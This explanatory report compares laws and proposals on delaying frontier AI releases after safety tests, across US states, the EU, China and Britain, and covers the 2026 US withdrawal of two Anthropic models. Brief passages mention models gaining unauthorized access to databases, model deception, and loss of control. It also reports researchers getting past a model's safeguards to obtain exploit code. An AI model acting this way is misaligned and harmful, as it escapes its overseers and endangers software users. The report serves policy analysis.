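# Legal duties to delay AI releases after government safety tests find risks

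## What would a legal duty to delay a release require?

Governments test some of the most capable AI models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, a legal duty to delay would require the developer to withhold the model for a set time or until someone fixes the problem. Little existing law imposes such a duty. The main US state statutes require developers to publish their safety assessments but let them choose the launch date, and the US government used other means when it held back particular models in 2026.

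A law imposing a duty to delay a release must define which models it covers and what counts as a release. It must also state who can order a delay, what evidence they need, and what happens if no official decides before the planned release date.

### Frontier models, release and internal use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators have mostly defined such models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law on frontier models; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces it. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "foundation model" is one that learned from a broad data set, produces many kinds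 of output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, uses the same threshold; LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In a policy proposal of June 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, suggested a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with a test of the company's AI revenue or research spending.

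Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that built it. Statutes usually call this "deployment". Under SB 53, sharing a model with outsiders does not count as deployment if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it, so giving a model to a government tester is not a release.

Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, and it can begin months before any launch. Legislators have differed on whether to treat it like release. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records that the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The later amendment, in the text from the New York State Senate, defines the word as making a model available to a third party. SB 53 treats internal use separately from release and requires large developers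 to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A delay that applies only to release would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control or speeding up the building of a more dangerous successor, because neither requires outside customers.

### What a pre-release test looks for, and who runs it

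Testers look for abilities that could contribute to deaths or damage on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four areas of concern, which overlap with what governments examine:

- help with biological weapons, such as making it easier for an attacker to develop a dangerous virus;
- cyberattack, above all finding serious software flaws in large numbers;
- loss of control, where a system acts outside its developer's control;
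- automated research, where AI systems take over the work of improving AI and so amplify the other dangers.

The biological tests are an example of such an examination. Britain's institute has run studies in which novices attempted difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices could succeed, and that models were much more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings are about general laboratory skill and do not show that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon, which involves further steps.

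The developer normally tests first. Under SB 53, a large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes them in a published safety framework. CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, tests models under agreements with the companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. The results are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements". The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards among the subjects covered.

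Private evaluators are the remaining group. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved such evaluators, but does not require them to involve any in a particular test. The FRONTIER Act would go further by licensing private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The very largest developers would have to retain IVOs to judge whether the developers control catastrophic risk. Both the bill and SB 53 define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

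### Six legal designs

A *test-and-report duty* requires the developer to test the model and disclose the results, but gives nobody the power to stop the release. SB 53 imposes this kind of duty. The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it may publish the report and release the model at the same time.

A *waiting period* sets a fixed time between notifying the government and releasing the model. When it ends, the developer may release the model unless the government has acted. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal resembles this design. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. For the government to act on what it finds during a waiting period, it also needs one of the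 blocking powers described below.

Under an *approval rule*, also called licensing or preclearance, release is illegal until a regulator approves it. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act contains one. The House bill would forbid a large developer to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and filing it involves no judgement about the model. Anthropic's proposal has no approval rule either, although Khan's comparison of it to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime for aircraft might suggest one. Under the proposal, a company that has completed its evaluations may release, and the agency has to identify a violation before it can seek to stop anything.

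A *suspension power* lets an agency halt or restrict a model by its own order, before or after release. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce this power when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the power would also cover development and internal use.

With a *court-ordered block*, only a judge can halt a release, after the government has made its case. Anthropic suggests this as one safeguard against overreach. The agency could pursue remedies only by filing a lawsuit, perhaps with temporary measures where catastrophe is imminent. Under a suspension power, the developer has to bring the court challenge, and under the House bill the order would stay in effect in the meantime unless the court decided otherwise.

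The last design, a *duty not to release*, is a statutory ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The developer must apply the ban to itself, without waiting for an order. Two US legislatures have passed such a ban, but neither ban survived. California's *SB 1047* would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition when the legislature passed it. The governor's amendments removed the prohibition, leaving a law about transparency and reporting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes.

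Legislators can combine these designs, and some combinations are nearly unavoidable. For example, New York's original ban relied on the attorney general to sue for penalties or an injunction, so a court could enforce the duty not to release by ordering the release blocked.

### One finding, three weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case, a developer is three weeks from a scheduled launch when a test finds that the model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, beyond what the novice could have found in public sources. The finding in this example is correct, though the accuracy of such tests is disputed.

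| Design | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-and-report duty | The developer, by publishing the result | Nobody has to prove the model safe or dangerous | The model launches on schedule; the missing report is a violation |
| Waiting period | The developer gives notice and waits; the government must use a blocking power before time runs out | The government | Once the developer has given notice, release becomes lawful when the period ends |
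| Approval rule | The developer applies and the regulator decides | The developer | The model stays unreleased |
| Suspension power | The agency, by issuing an order | The agency | The model launches on schedule |
| Court-ordered block | Government lawyers, by suing and persuading a judge | The government | The model launches on schedule |
| Duty not to release | The developer, by judging its own model and calling off the launch | Normally the government, if it later sues | The model launches, illegally if the risk is unreasonable |

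These entries describe the basic form of each design, and a statute could move the burden. Only the approval rule blocks a launch indefinitely if the agency doesn't respond. This protects the public when the regulator is overworked or timid, but it also means an understaffed agency could keep a harmless model off the market without finding anything wrong with it. Under a waiting period, the same agency could run out of time and let a dangerous model launch. Khan argues that the requirement in the OpenAI blueprint binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, because a late evaluation has the same legal effect as a clean one.

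It also matters when the waiting period starts. Suppose the period is 30 days, and the developer gave notice 30 days before its planned launch. If the finding arrives nine days later, officials have 21 days left. If the finding itself triggers the notice, officials have the full 30 days and the launch slips by nine. Both are short periods for designing a new safeguard and testing again.

The Secretary could use the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act to delay the pathogen model for longer. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger were too imminent. A provisional order takes effect when it is served. If the Secretary served it on the day of the finding, it would lapse within 45 days, at most 24 days after the planned launch, unless a final order replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal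 requires a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

A test-and-report duty does slightly more in this case than the table shows. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If that framework commits the company to withholding a model that helps novices with pathogens, launching the model anyway would break the law, and the company would face a civil penalty. But the company can weaken that commitment, because it may revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public also might not learn much from the transparency report, because the developer may redact details to protect public safety, and a pathogen result is an obvious candidate for redaction.

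Under a duty not to release, the company's own managers make the hardest decision. They have three weeks to decide what "unreasonable" means, with a commercial launch at stake. SB 1047 gave some guidance on whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. Because none of these factors was conclusive, a cautious company might hold back a model that a court would have allowed, and a less cautious one might release its model and defend the decision later.

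### What it means to find a risk

The answer in the pathogen case also depends on which version of the model the testers used, which the case so far doesn't specify. "Found a risk" could mean that they found a dangerous ability, a failed safeguard, or an unacceptable risk that remains after safeguards. SB 53 already reflects this distinction. It lists, as separate parts of a safety framework, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations a developer applies, and the review of whether those mitigations are adequate.

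A dangerous ability is something the model can do when nothing prevents it. NIST explains that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see everything the model can do. If the pathogen result came from such a version, it doesn't show whether a customer could get the same help from the product on sale. The case for delay is then fairly weak, unless the developer has no suitable safeguard ready. Anthropic points out that the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make viruses easier to develop. A rule that delayed every model with a dangerous biological ability would therefore delay medical uses too. Open-weight models are the exception, because a dangerous ability in one is already close to an actual danger. Anyone can download the trained parameters, nobody can recall them, and users can remove protections. SB 1047 required developers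 to consider such modifications in their testing.

A failed safeguard, such as a refusal or filter that testers got round, is a defect in the version meant for customers. The argument for a short delay is strong here because the developer has something specific to repair and a retest can show when the delay should end. Deciding which failures should trigger a delay is harder. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary of the British results, reports that safeguards have improved but remain vulnerable, and that protection varies substantially between developers and types of misuse. If a skilled team can eventually defeat most safeguards, a law that treated any breach as grounds for delay would apply to nearly every model. The law would have to specify how much effort a breach must take for the safeguard to count as good enough.

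Deciding whether a model's risk is unacceptable after safeguards means judging together how capable the model is, how well its protections hold, who might misuse it and how much harm could follow. Such a finding makes the strongest case for delay, but it is also the hardest to support with evidence, since no single test measures all of these factors. The proposals also differ on what to weigh. Anthropic would let the agency act where an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account". The FRONTIER Act would have private assessors judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this definition the benchmark for their work. The Secretary's emergency power in the same bill depends only on the risk. The pathogen model could therefore satisfy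 an assessor because of its value to medicine and still meet the legal test for suspension.

Government tests often measure what a model can do, while most proposals for stopping a release depend on the risk that remains in the finished product. Someone therefore has to estimate how well the product's safeguards will withstand the people likely to attack them. The developer makes this estimate first under a duty not to release, the agency makes it under a suspension power, and a judge who may never have seen such a test makes it under a court-ordered block.

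## Which laws already let a government delay a release?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires testing and reporting for frontier models, but none of these laws lets the state delay a release. European Union law lets the European Commission suspend general-purpose models. China in effect requires approval for chatbots and similar public services, although its tests mostly cover the content of the answers. Britain has no statute on the subject and tests models by agreement with the companies.

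SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois do not begin until 2028. A federal law could still override all three laws.

### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12(c)). A large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The report can come out on launch day. The section does not make the launch depend on the results, and no state agency has to read them first.

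The state may not learn of a dangerous test result before the public does. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition covers harm that has already happened and certain kinds of deception by a model outside a test designed to provoke it, so it doesn't include a test showing that an unreleased model can help a novice with a pathogen. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would usually arrive too late for a launch three weeks away.

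Section 22757.15 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports, but the penalty section does not mention them.

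SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees. A safety tester whose employer retaliates against her for warning the attorney general about a catastrophic danger can ask a court for temporary relief, but the act does not provide for an injunction against releasing the model she warned about. Because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, the attorney general might try California's unfair-competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. That case would be harder to bring if the company had followed all its procedures and the model was dangerous anyway than if the company had broken a rule, such as by ignoring its own framework.

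Section 22757.12(a) requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". The statute doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must not deploy. The attorney general could enforce a firm threshold that a company wrote into its framework, but would have very little to enforce if the company promised only to weigh the results of its assessments.

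*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, defends this restraint. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly argues that legislators should begin with mandatory disclosure because advances in AI would soon make more detailed rules outdated.

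The case for disclosure is reasonable but limited. A legislature that wanted to write a delay rule would need to know what the tests find, how often they find it and what companies do next, and SB 53 should produce some of that information. Checking it is harder because SB 53 gives no California agency a right to test a model, so officials must rely on documents the company wrote, incident reports and whatever employees tell them. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, but nobody in California has the power to allow or refuse deployment.

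### New York and Illinois

New York's final text, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. Section 1421(3) also requires the transparency report to appear before or at launch. The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each element of its framework, which is slightly more than California requires. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under section 1427, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

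Section 1428 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's name, offices, main owners and contact people, but nothing about the model's risks. The regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, does not decide whether the model is safe enough, and the section gives it no power to shut the model off. If a company fails to file, the office can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is late, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid costs.

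The office can make rules, however. Section 1429 lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having safety frameworks sent to the office. A rule requiring companies to report a dangerous test result before launch would fit that wording fairly well, but requiring them to wait for a reply would be much harder to justify, since the section covers reporting and publication and the statute elsewhere allows disclosure on launch day. New York officials could therefore get earlier warning than California's, but they would still have no power to order a delay.

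Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, Public Act 104-0538), on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under section 10(d) of the engrossed bill, an official text from before final passage, the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor can have no financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It sees the unredacted versions of the documents the company has published.

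The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's framework and disclosure duties, which include following its own framework, but does not have to test the model. Because audits are yearly, the auditor may discover many months after a launch that the company skipped a step it had promised to take. The company has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The auditor cannot block a release, but audits could still change behavior before a launch, because managers who expect one have a reason to follow their own procedures.

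The rest of the engrossed bill resembles the New York law. Section 10(c) allows the transparency report to appear on launch day. Section 18 requires a disclosure statement from January 2027, with the same $1,000 daily penalty, and section 25 caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The bill contains no power to stop a release. Levi and colleagues likewise identify the audit, rather than any power to block a release, as the signed law's significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

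### What became of the duty not to release

California and New York nearly enacted stronger laws. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and where their capabilities were heading. He did not reject regulation before harm occurs. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduces in part, he called for "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53, which the committee's analysis called a "light-touch approach".

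Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reports that California gave up prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board before enacting SB 53. It concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, because the law also requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But SB 53 contains nothing to replace the prohibitions on deployment.

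New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would have applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training. According to Lawfare, these developers would have needed "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, and the attorney general could have sued those that failed to put them in place. Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

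Section 2 of S. 8828, the enacted amendment, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it. The new article, which takes effect in January 2027, does not ban the release of a dangerous model. It also removes the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, and section 1427 now provides only for a civil penalty. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which would have been around March 19, 2026, but the governor did not sign the amendment until March 27. If those dates are applied literally, New York law may have included a duty not to release dangerous models for about eight days.

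One trace of the idea remains in the findings that introduce both states' laws, where legislators wrote that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". A court might use such a finding to interpret an unclear provision, but it does not oblige anyone to cancel a launch. The mandatory audits from SB 1047 have had more success, since Illinois has now enacted its own version.

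Newsom's objection rested on a lack of evidence, but Ziosi and colleagues report that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to external databases. These findings weaken the argument that legislators know too little to try banning unreasonable risk, though they do not prove that a ban would work, because somebody would still have to decide what is unreasonable.

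The sponsors of the three state laws seem to think that legislation is moving too slowly. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (September 2026) asked developers to negotiate a voluntary pacing framework among themselves that outside parties could verify. The sponsors' own laws cannot order these companies to delay a release. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, and that AI would likely advance faster than governments could act. They did not offer the framework as a replacement for legislation.

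### The European Union

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers more models and gives officials more power over them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with the European rules, notes that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. For example, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in the three state laws.

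The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 52 does not make the developer wait for an answer before release. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. Because of the duty to mitigate, a developer that found a serious danger, published it and did nothing else would break Article 55, even though it would satisfy much of SB 53.

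Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or by other technical means. No US state has a comparable right.

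Under Article 93, the Commission may request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article does not state this condition for a restriction or recall, though the Commission would presumably want such a finding before taking the more drastic step. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding.

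Although the law calls it a request, a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores it faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. The same limit applies to developers that breach their other duties or refuse access for an evaluation. The fines go to the public purse. Other laws, including the Product Liability Directive, govern compensation for injured people.

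It is less certain whether the Commission could use Article 93 to postpone a first release. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and under one of its recitals, the duties on model providers apply once the model is on the market. Under another recital, developers are expected to evaluate the model before then. On a cautious reading, the Commission can act only from the day of launch, though a bolder reading of "restrict the making available" would also cover a launch that has been announced but has not happened. The difference may amount to a few days of public access for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. An open-weight model cannot be recalled after release, so a power that begins at launch could come too late to have any effect.

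A European order also applies only to the European market, so the developer could still release the model elsewhere. It could also choose to release the model outside Europe first, which would satisfy the Commission but give attackers in other countries access to it.

The Act's duties on model developers have applied since August 2, 2025, with two more years for models that were already on the market. The Commission's powers to evaluate and restrict models, and to fine their developers, were to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but kept the August 2026 date for the powers over models. On that timetable, the Commission had held these powers for four months by December 2026, which is too short a time to develop a settled practice on when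 a restriction is "necessary and appropriate".

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, comes closer to the ban that California and New York dropped. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to set criteria for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges those risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take appropriate steps, which can include withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

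This is a duty not to release a model, which the company applies to itself. It also covers internal use and further development. In the pathogen case, a signatory whose criteria ruled out giving novices that kind of help would have to hold the model back until it had fixed the problem. The company writes the criteria, as it does with a framework under SB 53, so it can set a lenient standard. The difference is that signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can question the reasoning and use its powers under Articles 92 and 93 if the answers are poor.

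Breaking the code is not an offense in itself. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with Article 55, while a company that doesn't sign must show this by other adequate means. A signatory that released a model it had judged unacceptable could no longer rely on the code to show compliance, and its own judgment would be the best evidence against it. Meta, which refused to sign, must still comply with Article 55 but is not bound by the code's specific promise to withhold such a model.

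### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, make companies wait before a public launch. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, and regulators apply this to general-purpose chatbots. The text refers to filing rather than permission, but in practice the rule works as an approval requirement because the Cyberspace Administration of China must accept a company's filing before the service opens to the public.

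The tests have little to do with catastrophic risk. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document listing 31 risks that the assessment should cover. They fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialized services. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

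A government with the strictest of the six designs could therefore clear the pathogen model. The sampled questions might not cover laboratory work, and a 95 percent refusal rate on prohibited topics would not reassure a biosecurity specialist, because a user can reword a refused question and ask again. A harmless model, meanwhile, might wait for months because its answers about Chinese politics were unsatisfactory. How well an approval rule protects the public depends on its test, so a legislature that copied China's procedure would still have to write a test for the risks it wanted to prevent.

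China's generative AI measures set no deadline for the whole approval process. The country's older rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but approval of a generative service has generally taken months. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public more than five months later, on August 31. It was among the first group of services to gain clearance. Part of that wait came before the measures took effect, so it does not show exactly how long the review takes. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative services.

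Companies that break the rules face warnings and orders to correct the problem. Under Article 21, officials can suspend the service if a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, and the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws also apply. The measures don't cover organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a developer's internal use. They also suit hosted chatbots better than open-weight models, which people can run without using any service from the developer.

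### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers, but no law requires developers to use it. Developers cooperate voluntarily and are free to release a model whatever the institute finds. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing compulsory.

Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he gave two reasons in a BBC interview. He said companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, so a British law could do little to constrain them. He added that if Britain acted alone, it might lose access to foreign technology, including the systems it would need to defend itself against the risks.

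Both reasons are stronger objections to a delay than to a test. If Britain alone held back a model with strong hacking abilities, attackers abroad could use it while British hospitals and banks waited for the version that would help them find their own weaknesses. A duty to submit to testing would burden a cooperative developer much less, because the institute already examines frontier models. It would mainly affect a company that stopped cooperating. Reynolds's argument depends on whether such a company would rather leave the British market than hand over a model for a few weeks. He has not shown that it would, but a minister cannot easily find out without risking its departure.

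A day earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had argued nearly the opposite. She called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She said the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI, while the institute's funding is £80 million, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one. Her proposal covered access and evaluation, but not a power to block a model after a bad result.

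The British government plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to propose an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham has outlined plans to seek common technical standards, transparency and independent verification. According to Business Quarter, the government's immediate position is to secure that agreement first, without a separate British testing requirement. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks end, and Liam Byrne, who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, is among those pressing for stronger domestic oversight.

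### The laws compared

| Law or policy | Status in December 2026 | Legal design | Required before release | Who can stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Test-and-report duty | Transparency report, by launch day | Nobody under the act | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; effective January 1, 2027 | Test-and-report duty | The same report, and a company disclosure statement on file | Nobody under the act | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing |
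| Illinois, SB 315 (details from the engrossed bill) | Enacted; filing from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | Test-and-report duty with a yearly audit | The same report and statement | Nobody under the bill's text | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing |
| EU AI Act | Model duties since August 2025; Commission powers scheduled from August 2026 | Test-and-report duty, duty to mitigate, and suspension power | Evaluation and mitigation of systemic risk; notice to the Commission | The Commission, at least once the model is on the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
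| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for signatories | Duty not to release | The company's own finding that the risk is acceptable | The company | None under the code itself; fines under the AI Act may apply |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Approval rule in practice | Security assessment and accepted filing | The Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
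| Britain | No statute | None; voluntary testing | Nothing | Nobody under a frontier AI law | None |

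## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026?

In 2026 the US government held back three AI models without a statute written for that purpose. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials did not publish a test result to justify either delay, and the framework they have since adopted for such reviews is secret.

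### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Anthropic voluntarily imposed the first restriction of the year. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from general release and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the president's June executive order on AI to this announcement.

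President Trump cancelled a May 21 signing event for an executive order on AI because he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. An earlier draft had sought 90 days of access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 reduced this to a month.

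Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns cyber capabilities, a narrower scope than much of the later debate suggests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The ability to help a novice with a pathogen would not qualify a model.

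Under section 3(b), a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That first limited release may come before the public launch. The developer and the government can choose these early partners together. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not cover what happens if the government finds something dangerous.

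Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between this clause and what Commerce did ten days later. The two are hard to reconcile as policy but legally compatible, because the clause limits only what section 3 authorizes. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce relied on one of those powers.

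### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior.

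Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, made the finding that led to the withdrawal. They got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns to the White House.

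At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without an individual license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

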